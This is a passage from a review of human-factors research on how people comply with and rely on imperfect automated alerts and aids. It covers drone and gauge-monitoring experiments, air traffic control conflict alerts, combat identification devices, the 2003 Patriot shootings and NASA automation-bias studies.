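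The eye movements show where the time went. After an alert, pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges within about four seconds, as promptly as pilots whose aid was perfect. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds, hardly less than the unaided pilots took to notice a failure by themselves. They then needed about seven more seconds to report it, which Wickens and colleagues interpret as time spent making sure that the alert was true. (They do not state whether a failure that nobody reported entered the average as 30 seconds, the longest a failure could last. If it did, part of those seven seconds is an artefact of the scoring.)

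When the miss-prone aid was silent, pilots using it spent more time looking at the gauges and less time looking at the camera view than pilots who had no aid. The extra time on the gauges did not make them better at detecting failures. They also found the fewest camouflaged targets, though the differences between the groups on this task only approached statistical significance.

The results so far fit the idea of two separate behaviours fairly well, but the samples are small. Most of the tests involve about 30 pilots, with seven or eight in each group. The published shares of looking time also add up to between 104% and 111%, so the order of the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

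One result did not fit. When their aid was silent, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid spent about twice as much time on the gauges as pilots with the perfect aid, and almost as much as pilots with no aid. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made them suspicious of the whole system. But this aid had also missed one failure, so pilots who noticed the miss had a reason to check the gauges during silence.

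### An aid whose silence was perfect

The next experiment removed this ambiguity. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published as a journal article in 2007), one group used an aid that gave dozens of false alarms but missed no failures, while another used an aid that missed dozens of failures but gave no false alarms.

The participants were 32 undergraduates. They used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge lower on the screen. This gauge was harder to read than the earlier gauges, which had only green and red zones. A bar around the outside showed thousands, a needle showed hundreds, and two boxes gave the ideal value and the permitted deviation, for instance 5,500 and 800. The students had to work out the current value and press a key if it was outside the permitted range.

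After practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure. Failures and false alarms began 5 to 12 seconds into a trial. At the end of each trial, the screen flashed green for a right answer or red for a wrong one. The researchers again told students which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
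| Alarms in 80 trials | none | 40 | 72 | 8 |
| Alarms that were true | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Silent trials without a failure | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Students' sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

The two unreliable aids were each right in 48 of 80 trials, but one erred by missing failures and the other by raising false alarms. Misses did not affect compliance. When one of the eight alarms sounded, students with the miss-prone aid responded as fast as students with a perfect one. False alarms slowed responses a great deal and made students worse at telling a failure from normal running than students who had no aid.

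The critical measure was tracking error on the joystick task, which Dixon and colleagues counted only from the start of each trial until a failure or alarm began. During that time, students with the false-alarm-prone aid could safely ignore the gauge, because the aid always sounded when something was wrong. They should therefore have tracked as well as students with the perfect aid. Instead, their average error was 243, compared with 182 for students with the miss-prone aid and between about 100 and 130 for those with a perfect aid or none. Chance could explain the difference between the two unreliable aids, but almost certainly not the difference between the false-alarm-prone aid and the perfect one, which persisted when the researchers looked only at trials without a failure or alarm.

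False alarms thus harmed both behaviours, while misses harmed only one, and Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms are worse overall. They say the earlier drone experiments, which first suggested that the two behaviours were independent, had already shown signs that false alarms affected both, but had too little data to establish it. In two other Illinois simulations, one with an aid for the target search and one with several drones, false alarms had disrupted people's other work about as much as misses did.

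An experimenter who recorded only the students' final answers would have concluded that false alarms did not change how much students relied on the aid's silence. When the aid was correctly silent, 92% of the answers in the false-alarm group agreed with it, compared with 93% in the group with the perfect aid. But the students in the false-alarm group accepted the silence only after attending to the gauge.

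### Noise, preparation or a general loss of trust

Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations for why the false-alarm group's tracking was worse while the alarm was silent. The simplest is interruption, since the group heard 72 alarms and a sudden sound pulls attention away from a task. But the tracking measure covered only the time before the alarm, so the sound itself can't have caused the errors, although students may have been bracing for it.

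The students may also have been preparing for an alarm. In this group one came in nine trials out of ten, always within the first 12 seconds, and it was false almost half the time. A student who knew that a check was coming had some reason to start reading the awkward gauge early. Dixon and colleagues doubt this, because early reading should have made responses faster, and these students responded more slowly than students with no aid. Their objection is fair as far as the slow responses go, but preparation could still account for some of the poor tracking. If it does, the students still trusted that silence meant nothing was wrong, but expected an alarm soon.

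Later researchers paid more attention to how noticeable each kind of error is. People notice a false alarm immediately, because they hear it, look and find nothing. They may discover a miss much later or never. If false alarms are more noticeable, they could erode trust in the aid as a whole, so that the user also stops trusting it when it is silent. This explanation doesn't fit the experiment that prompted it very well. Students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures it had missed, and the red flash marked the rest, so they almost certainly knew about the misses.

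The students' results bear on whether people have one kind of trust in an alarm system or two. If there are two, experience with alarms governs compliance and experience with silences governs reliance on silence. If there is only one, every error lowers it, which affects both behaviors. A single kind of trust could explain the students' results, although they look like evidence against both accounts. It would fit if misses lower trust a little and false alarms lower it a lot, and if people begin to doubt silences as soon as trust slips but keep obeying alarms until it has fallen a long way. Misses would then harm only reliance on silence, while false alarms would harm both. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot rule out this explanation.

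If trust were a single quantity, people should both comply more with the aid they trust more and rely more on its silence. It would be evidence against this if people complied more with aid A than with aid B but relied more on B's silence.

### Errors that were equally easy to see

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid, in a task designed to make false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid's alerts and relied more on the false-alarm-prone aid's silence. Their trust ratings fell by similar amounts with both aids.

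Yamani (2025), one of the researchers, reports in the talk *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* that the unreliable aids were right 70% of the time and that trust grew over the session only among people with a perfect aid. Loss of trust statistically explained part of the effect of errors on compliance, but none of their effect on how much people relied on the aid's silence.

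In an earlier experiment with 88 participants, reported in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, false alarms likewise affected compliance but not reliance on silence. The proposed reason for trust's uneven role is that trust matters when a person faces an obvious choice and something is at risk. An alarm presents such a choice because the user has to act or decline to act. During silence, a person can usually keep relying on the aid, or stop, without making a decision about it. Sanchez's participants may have been doing something similar when they stopped checking during silence long before they stopped checking alarms.

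Jackson and colleagues' results seem to settle that the two behaviours can separate even when the errors are equally visible. They also count against the idea that false alarms are inherently worse for trust. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Ye, Liu and Butz, 2025) reports the reverse in a driving simulator, where drivers trusted an automated car more after false alarms than after misses. The people in the combine also trusted the automation more after false alarms.

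These results contradict those of Dixon and colleagues less than they might appear to, though. False alarms can lower reliance on silence even if misses lower it more. Dixon and colleagues also measured the damage relative to a perfect aid, and found it in a second task rather than in students' final answers.

Another problem is that Yamani defines compliance as agreement with the aid when it signals, and reliance as agreement when it does not. Schuler warns that agreement is a misleading measure when people can see the truth for themselves. Someone who checks everything and trusts nothing will agree with 90% of alarms if 90% are true, and with half if half are true. This person would still show the crossover, because a miss-prone aid's alarms are more often correct, as are a false-alarm-prone aid's silences. If participants in Jackson and colleagues' study could judge the drones' paths themselves,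 such checking may explain some of the crossover. Ruling this out would require a record of when people checked, such as eye movements or the keypresses Sanchez used.

### A lower threshold that helped

The strongest evidence against treating false alarms as the worse error comes from the same laboratory. In the traffic-display experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, a lower alert threshold produced more false alarms and fewer misses, but no more errors in total. With the lower threshold, student pilots' sensitivity to conflicts rose from 1.89 to 3.38, and their tracking error fell from about 274 to 245. They took about a second longer to respond when the tracking task was stable, which is a mild cry-wolf effect. The delay may have helped by giving each conflict more time to become clear.

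Wickens and Colcombe say they cannot fully explain such a large improvement. Each threshold had its own group of only 12 pilots, and the second group may simply have been better. The advantage for the concurrent task is also uncertain. In a dissertation, Colcombe found that aids with more false alarms made tracking worse and working memory less accurate.

Still, the contrast with the gauge-reading students makes sense given how often the alarms were true in each study. About 70% of the pilots' alarms were true even at the lower threshold, compared with 56% of the students' alarms, which occurred in nine trials out of ten. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems where most alarms are false. The aids used for comparison also differed, since the pilots' aid had equal numbers of misses and false alarms, while the students' aid never gave a false alarm.

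### How closely dependence follows reliability

A single experiment with eight or twelve people per group can't establish much about the general pattern, so it helps to pool several. Schuler combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. The search began with 25,823 records, and most of those discarded were not experiments on people.

The analysis separates following an aid blindly from following it after a check. For every ten-point rise in the share of alarms that were true, people blindly followed about seven percentage points more of them, and for every ten-point rise in the share of silences that were safe, they blindly accepted about nine points more. The difference between these two increases could easily be chance. With the same rises, checking fell by about five points for alarms and nine for silences.

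So people follow the predictive values about equally for alarms and silences. This gives some support to Meyer and little to the idea that one type of error affects people more than the other. But the slope is below one, which also fits the earlier finding that people do not adjust far enough. The figures for checking come from only two or three articles and could change substantially with a few more.

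Some researchers think that people are more sensitive to misses than to false alarms. Schuler cites an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which blind compliance dropped by about a quarter when the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance dropped by the same amount when the share of safe silences fell only from 98% to 93%. However, the error rates rose by similar factors. The chance that an alarm was false tripled from 10% to 30%, and the chance that a silence was unsafe rose 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7%. People may be responding to how often the aid is wrong, in which case they are about equally sensitive to false alarms and misses.

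### The 70% threshold

The best-known number in this literature comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon. They collected 35 comparisons, from 20 studies, of people working with and without a diagnostic aid. As Schuler recounts, they fitted a line to the aid's benefit or harm at each level of reliability, and the line crossed zero at about 70%. Below that, people on average did worse with the aid than without it.

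Designers should not treat the 70% threshold as fixed, because it might well differ for people with better training or a different task. Reliability accounted for 41% of the variation in the results, which leaves more than half to other factors. Theory also gives no reason to expect a fixed threshold. An ideal user would give a poor aid little weight and a useless one none, so the aid could do no harm apart from the interruptions. An aid becomes worse than none only when people give it too much weight or spend too much effort on it. The 70% figure therefore reflects how participants in those experiments used their aids.

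In the drone study by Wickens and colleagues, pilots with aids that were 60% reliable reported failures faster than unaided pilots in quiet periods but detected far fewer in busy ones. The same aid could therefore be worth having in one part of a flight and not in another.

The effect of an imperfect aid also depends on how well people do without help. The gauge-reading students had a sensitivity of 3.03 on their own, and even a perfect aid raised it only to 3.20. An imperfect aid could therefore hardly improve their detection of failures, but its errors could still do harm. Such an aid has more room to help people who can barely see the target.

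The studies also calculate reliability differently. In the eye-tracking study, 60% meant four errors against ten failures. In the gauge-reading study, it meant 32 errors in 80 trials, counting correct silences. If only one event in a hundred is dangerous, an aid that never made a sound would be 99% reliable by the second method, but worthless. Comparing a control-room aid with the 70% figure is therefore pointless until someone specifies which events to count.

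Schuler found that people follow an aid blindly more often than they check it once its predictive value passes about 70% for alarms and 60% for silences, and takes this as a sign that people check appropriately. These figures are close to Wickens and Dixon's well-known threshold, but the resemblance is probably a coincidence, because their threshold is the point at which an aid improves performance over working alone. The effort of checking and the harm from errors vary so much between jobs that no single percentage can be right for all of them.

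### Real controllers and real conflict alerts

All of these aids failed far more often than most equipment people would buy. Yamani calls error rates of about 30% unrealistically high. But air traffic control does have many alarms that are mostly false. Controllers who handle aircraft between airports use a conflict alert, which warns that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow.

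Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts from five US facilities. For each one, they determined whether the alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how long this took and whether the aircraft lost the required separation.

In the air traffic study, 47% of the alerts were false. The other 53% were true, close to the 56% that made the Illinois students slow and suspicious. Yet controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts were no more likely than others to ignore true alerts and no slower to respond to them, although the laboratory result suggests they would be. They also had no more losses of separation.

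With only five facilities, there are only five false-alert rates to compare, and differences in traffic, airspace or staffing between the facilities could conceal a modest cry-wolf effect. The radar tracks also show only what the aircraft did, so a controller who dismissed an alert at a glance would look the same as one who studied the situation and left the aircraft alone. But an effect as large as the one in the busy drone pilots, who failed to report more than half of the system failures, would have been hard to overlook.

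One reason for its absence, visible in the data, is that controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They had already seen the conflict developing and dealt with it, so it hardly mattered whether they trusted the alert. The drone pilot watched gauges as a secondary task to flying and searching, whereas watching for conflicts is controllers' main job, and the raw data are always on their screens.

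Being able to check an alarm also seems to matter, as Sanchez argued. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments in a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were true 10% to 90% of the time. When participants could not check an alarm, many ignored the unreliable ones. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. They went back to ignoring alarms only when the researchers made the other task harder.

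This agrees with the drone results, where false alarms were harmful in busy periods. It also suggests that a cry-wolf effect might still appear among controllers on overloaded shifts, when they have no time to examine alerts. An average over 497 alerts at all levels of traffic would not be a sensitive test for such an effect.

Other field studies show how common nuisance alerts can be, but they are less useful for judging how controllers react. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates partly on how many alerts controllers responded to, so the estimates can't show whether controllers neglect true alerts, because neglect would make a true alert look more like a nuisance.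 *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reported that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but that many alerts were very brief, and not responding to those may be good practice.

*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes an extreme case. Experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of traffic in West African upper airspace and judged 313 of them false. Most of the controllers there may never have seen a true alert, so the US result offers little reassurance about them. Checking every alert makes sense when half are true, but when fewer than one in a hundred is, only the severity of a collision can justify it, and even conscientious controllers may stop.

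### One missing highlight

Newer systems do more than sound an alert. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people one or both of two aids in simulated air traffic control. One highlighted pairs of aircraft that were in conflict or would narrowly miss each other, and left the person to decide what to do. The other resolved conflicts by itself. The automation failed once for each participant.

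When the resolving aid failed, people who also had working highlights noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people without highlights, and the share who missed it altogether was eight percentage points lower. When the highlights failed too, the share who missed the conflict was 15 points higher than in the group with only the resolving aid. People who had only the highlights did worst. When the highlights failed, the share of them who missed the conflict was 42 points higher than in the group with only the resolving aid, although they were supposed to find and resolve conflicts themselves.

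The highlighting aid was, in effect, designed in a way that made it prone to false alarms. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a similar aid, which highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths. The experimenters told participants that a highlighted pair was not necessarily in conflict, so participants had to check the highlighted pairs. Until the failure, they had no reason to check any others.

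The many harmless highlights evidently did not keep people alert to the rest of the screen, though they should have if false alarms always made people rely less on an aid's silence. False alarms did seem to have that effect on the gauge-reading students, but those alarms were plainly wrong. A near miss may not feel like an error to someone who has been expecting it, and it gives no reason to think that the aid overlooks things.

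Bowden and colleagues conclude that participants over-relied on the highlights. This is harder to establish when the benefits of checking are weighed against its drawbacks, because searching every unmarked pair for a single failure would have taken time from the rest of the traffic. The aid had never missed a conflict before that failure, so participants had little reason to make that search.

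## Combat identification: telling friend from foe with an imperfect aid

Soldiers have to decide whether a person or aircraft is an enemy, a task the military calls combat identification. Most aids for this task detect friends, unlike the alarms described so far, which detect threats. Their errors can lead soldiers to shoot at their own side, which armed forces call fratricide.

### An answer means "friend", and no answer means only "unknown"

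*Combat Identification (15au)*, a report on a Canadian defence research project (Bryant, 2009), describes a device for infantry. An interrogator on the soldier's rifle sends out a laser signal, and transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets decode it and reply. A reply means the person in the sights is almost certainly a friend. If there is no reply, the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken, so the device can only report "unknown".

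The "unknown" report is less reliable as a sign of an enemy. In an invented example, a soldier checks 40 enemies, 40 friends and 20 civilians, and one friendly transponder in ten is broken. The device correctly identifies 36 friends and reports the other 64 people (40 enemies, 20 civilians and 4 friends) as unknown. A soldier who took "unknown" to mean "enemy" would be right 62.5% of the time.

Now suppose the soldier moves to an area with 80 friends, 15 civilians and 5 enemies. The same device reports 28 people as unknown: 8 friends, all 15 civilians and all 5 enemies. The "friend" reports are as trustworthy as before, but someone who shot at every unknown would now hit more friends than enemies. Better transponders would remove the friends from the unknown group but not the civilians.

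### Why people reject an aid that outperforms them

Dzindolet and colleagues studied a simpler aid in *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001). They showed 91 students 226 slides of terrain and asked whether each one contained a soldier. Some students had no aid, and others had one that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

The 90% aid would be wrong on about 23 slides and the 60% aid on about 90. A student who could hardly see the soldiers would do best to follow the 90% aid every time, so agreeing with a wrong answer was not necessarily misuse.

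In a 2002 paper, the same group reported that students tended to rely on themselves. Students also rated automated aids above human ones on questionnaires, yet in the task they were more likely to underuse the automated aid. The researchers explained that people expect human advisers to make mistakes but expect machines to be perfect, so a machine that makes a mistake seems broken.

Three further experiments, published in 2003 as *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, support this account. Students initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after they saw it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was more accurate than they were. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, students trusted and relied on it more.

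The explanation also increased reliance when the aid was too unreliable to justify it. This makes sense, because knowing why an aid makes errors doesn't tell people how often it will make them. An explanation can keep people from giving up on a good aid, but they need to know an aid's error rate to judge whether it is good.

### Measuring reliance by how readily people shoot

In a 2009 study of simulated combat, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an aid is. Their 24 participants identified targets both without an aid and with a rifle-mounted one. The aid's "unknown" reply was right 67% of the time in one condition and 80% in another. The researchers told half of the participants these figures.

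The researchers measured reliance by response bias, a person's threshold for shooting. Bryant explains that researchers can calculate this bias from the share of enemies and the share of friends that a participant shoots, and compare it with the statistically best bias for the task.

Signal detection theory gives a formula for how far the aid should shift β, the participant's threshold for shooting. Suppose friends and enemies are equally common and the two mistakes are equally bad. Without an aid, the best β is 1, so the participant should shoot when the target looks more like an enemy than a friend. If the aid responds "unknown" and that response is right 67% of the time, the target is twice as likely to be an enemy as a friend, and the best β falls to 0.5. If the response is right 80% of the time, the best β falls to 0.25, so the participant should shoot unless the target's appearance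 is more than four times as likely for a friend as for an enemy.

A participant whose β stays at 1 is ignoring the aid, and one whose β drops to 0.1 after an 80% reply is relying on it too much. Measuring reliance with β also avoids a problem with counting how often participants agree with the aid, which can make someone who ignores the aid but identifies targets accurately look reliant on it.

Many people would rather let an enemy go than shoot a friend, so they have a high β even without an aid. Wang and colleagues therefore used the difference in bias between conditions to avoid mistaking ordinary caution for distrust of the aid.

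Participants who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who did not. Bryant reports that participants struggled to estimate the aid's reliability for themselves. Those who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but believing it was reliable was not closely correlated with relying on it.

Bryant takes this to mean that trust links belief to reliance. The evidence is thin because, with 24 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant. In the project's next experiment, changing how participants activated the aid and the form of its feedback affected their trust but generally not their reliance, which counts slightly against Bryant's interpretation.

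Expecting a threat can also make people more likely to see an enemy. In another experiment from the project, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the soldiers they met were hostile. When their instructions included a warning of a general threat, they reported more soldiers as hostile. They did not recognise real enemies significantly better, and they misidentified friends and neutrals slightly more often. A soldier who already expects an attack may therefore give too much weight to an aid's "unknown" response.

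All of this evidence comes from simulations. The Canadian researchers had planned a field test but could not find a military exercise that gave them enough control over the conditions.

### Displaying the reliability and disclosing the mix of errors

Telling soldiers before a mission what percentage of the feedback is reliable is of limited use if that percentage changes as they move, so the Canadian project also tried displaying the reliability on the device. Neyedli and colleagues later published work on this question in *Beyond Identity* (2011).

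The project showed the aid's reliability either as a graphic that became dimmer and more degraded as reliability fell or as a continuous display of the proportion. It also compared designs that combined reliability and identification with designs that kept them apart. According to Bryant, participants distinguished friends from enemies better with the degrading graphic and relied on the aid more appropriately with the combined designs. Combining the information may have helped because a person about to shoot has little time to look in two places.

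An aid's mix of errors can also change while its overall accuracy stays the same. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), Knocton, Hunter and colleagues asked 70 people from a Canadian university community to look for mines in sonar images of the seabed. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Each participant used the aid at two settings, with 100 images per setting, and half of the images contained a mine.

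| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, in 50 images without a mine | 6 (12%) | 12 (24%) |
| Misses, in 50 images with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Overall accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| Alarms that were true | 39 of 45 (87%) | 45 of 57 (79%) |
| Silences that were safe | 44 of 55 (80%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |

Half the participants learned before each block whether the setting was high or low and what false-alarm rate to expect. The others knew only that the aid was imperfect and that this rate could change. Nobody received feedback on their answers during the experimental blocks, so the uninformed participants had to work out for themselves which rectangles were wrong.

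The informed group trusted the aid more (η² = 0.06), but neither group's trust depended on the setting. This agrees with Jackson and colleagues' finding that false alarms and misses lowered trust by similar amounts when they were equally noticeable. In Knocton and colleagues' experiment, novices may have found both kinds of error equally hard to notice.

Participants who weren't told about the aid's setting reported mines more readily when the aid was set to do so. Their response bias fell from 1.12 at the low setting to 1.01 at the high one, on a scale where zero is neutral and higher numbers mean more reluctance to report a mine. The informed group's bias changed little, from 1.12 to 1.09. Knocton and colleagues suggest that the uninformed group showed automation bias, since mines were equally common at both settings.

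That interpretation may be too harsh. The aid's own bias shifted by about 0.5 between the settings, while the uninformed group's bias shifted by only 0.11, about a fifth as much. Even if users had given every signal its proper weight, their bias would have shifted by about 0.05, assuming the person and the aid were equally good and erred on different images. The informed group's bias shifted by 0.03, so both groups were close to that ideal, and the experiment is weak evidence that disclosure made reliance more appropriate.

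Disclosure didn't make people significantly better at finding mines, either. Participants were right about 84% of the images in their second block without the aid, 81% with the low setting and 82% with the high one. They did no better with an 83% accurate aid than they or the aid did alone. If the two had made mistakes on different images, the best use of the aid would have given about 90% accuracy. People and software probably struggle with many of the same images, so the best achievable accuracy was lower.

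One reason may be that participants received the wrong number. The instructions presented the false-alarm rates, 12% and 24%, as shares of all trials, but they were shares of only the images without a mine. Even with the correct rates, participants would have needed to know how many mines the aid found and how common mines were to work out the predictive value of a rectangle, which was 87% or 79%. Wang and colleagues told their participants how reliable the "unknown" reply itself was, which people could apply directly. Knocton and colleagues recommend that future studies try disclosing the predictive value.

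### Cadets and the promise of testing

Real users may be told only that someone has tested the system, without a percentage. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) examined how people respond to such an assurance. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had attended university.

Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested.

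The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. The general public changed theirs about equally often, in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases. The cadets therefore paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. That should normally matter, but it didn't help here because the experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random at both levels of testing.

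Cadets also followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did, in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice compared with 9.0%. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice. The public got 52%, barely better than chance, so they had little to lose by taking advice. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so military education is only one of several possible explanations.

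The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and treats this as a sign that distrust of algorithms is more common than excessive trust. The figure is doubtful because, if only about half of the advice was correct, people would have had to reject about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count appears to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

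### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented field case involves Patriot, an American air defence system whose radar and computer classify approaching objects. An operator must authorise firing in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews' task was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US units. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

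The crew that shot down the Tornado on 22 March had received a false alarm from the computer and no identification reply from the aircraft. A British minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile while following its self-defence rules. The Tornado's identification transponder had failed, which made the aircraft an "unknown" to the battery. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that a power failure was the suspected cause and that the equipment had seemed to the aircrew to be working normally.

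Commanders then tried to rely on the system less. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recounts that they kept the launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone had checked the target again. Radar interference later produced a false ballistic missile track. A tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order effectively allowed the system to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

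This failure differed from the Tornado's because the director either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, and had not decided to believe the computer. The step that commanders had added to reduce reliance on the automation worked only if everyone remembered which mode the batteries were in.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft and nine engagements of enemy missiles. The two mistaken shootings amounted to about one in 20,000 sorties, but they were 18% of the 11 engagements. The only US engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile was the one that killed the Tornado's crew. The system's setting was suited to heavy missile attacks, and with so many friendly aircraft flying, even a tiny false-alarm rate was enough to make its alarms dangerous.

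### What the inquiries established about reliance

The official findings cover how the Army had prepared its crews more than what the crews were thinking. The Defense Science Board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also found that the electronic identification system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that batteries were often isolated from other sources of information. But it warned that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes.

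The British inquiry likewise found several causes of the Tornado's loss. The UK Ministry of Defence's list of contributory factors includes the criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement, crew training and the battery's autonomous operation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in accordance with existing procedures.

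There is also good evidence that the Army had neglected the skills operators needed to question the system. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the operators' skills in tracking aircraft. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's review, quotes classified inquiry reports that criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Operational tests had already shown that the computer misclassified objects, but operator training did not include this information. Like Wang and colleagues' uninformed participants, the crews had therefore not been told how reliable the aid was, and they had even less chance to learn this from experience.

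The claim that the operators showed automation bias is an inference. The general who requested the review had complained of an "absolute trust in automation", and Hawley's team adopted automation bias as part of its explanation. The team read the inquiry documents, interviewed knowledgeable people and observed training in 2004, but the general had asked it to explain how the Army had got into this situation, not to reconstruct the shootings again. The team's model is a plausible account of the organisation, but it can't show that a particular operator had good evidence against the computer's classification and disregarded it.

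An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. In a later account, Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says that both crews did what they had been trained to do. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and was hardly neutral about the system, but this defence of the crews fits the official findings on procedures and training.

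SpaceNews summarised the Defense Science Board as finding that Patriot had "too much autonomy", which likely contributed to the shootings. The board did recommend more operator involvement, but it had listed the automatic protocol alongside failures of identification and communication. The Cove, an Australian Army website, concludes from the Tornado case that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. That is true of the overly broad missile criteria, but it doesn't settle whether a better-informed crew would have overruled the classification in the time it had.

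Whether the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado over-relied on the system in the strict sense depends on how likely the missile label was to be correct, what other evidence the crew could have obtained, and what harm waiting could have caused if the missile had been real. The public findings do not settle these questions, but they support the conclusion that the Army had encouraged more trust than the system's known errors justified.

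After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to obtain permission, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so we don't know how much harm that degree of under-reliance would have done.

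## Airline cockpits: missing what the aid misses and following it when it is wrong

In a series of experiments for NASA in the 1990s, Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, then working with NASA's Ames Research Center, gave people an imperfect aid alongside instruments that were always right, and told them which was which. Anyone who missed an event or followed a wrong instruction therefore had the correct answer on the same screen. The inquiries into the Patriot shootings, by contrast, could not establish whether the crews had good evidence against the computer.

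### An imperfect aid beside perfect gauges

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates "flew" a simplified flight program on a desktop computer. Their main job was to use a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with an aircraft symbol. They also watched a map and a set of gauges. On the map, they had to press a red or blue button as the aircraft passed each red or blue triangle. If one gauge entered its red zone, they had to press that gauge's button, and if three did so at once, they had to press a reset button. If they didn't respond, a gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds.

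Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The session had 100 events in eight trials of just over eight minutes each. The aid handled 88 events correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six, for example naming the wrong button or reporting a gauge in the red zone when it was not. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments never did. Afterwards, all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate.

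| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 follows from the other totals. Students without the aid received no instructions, so they had no wrong ones to follow.)

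Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, while students without it overlooked 3% of the same events (η² of about 0.4). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time. Of the 39 students in the analysis, one followed none of the six wrong instructions and nine followed all of them. Skitka's discussion section gives the aided students' accuracy on the events the aid missed as 65%, but the averages in the results section put it at 59%.

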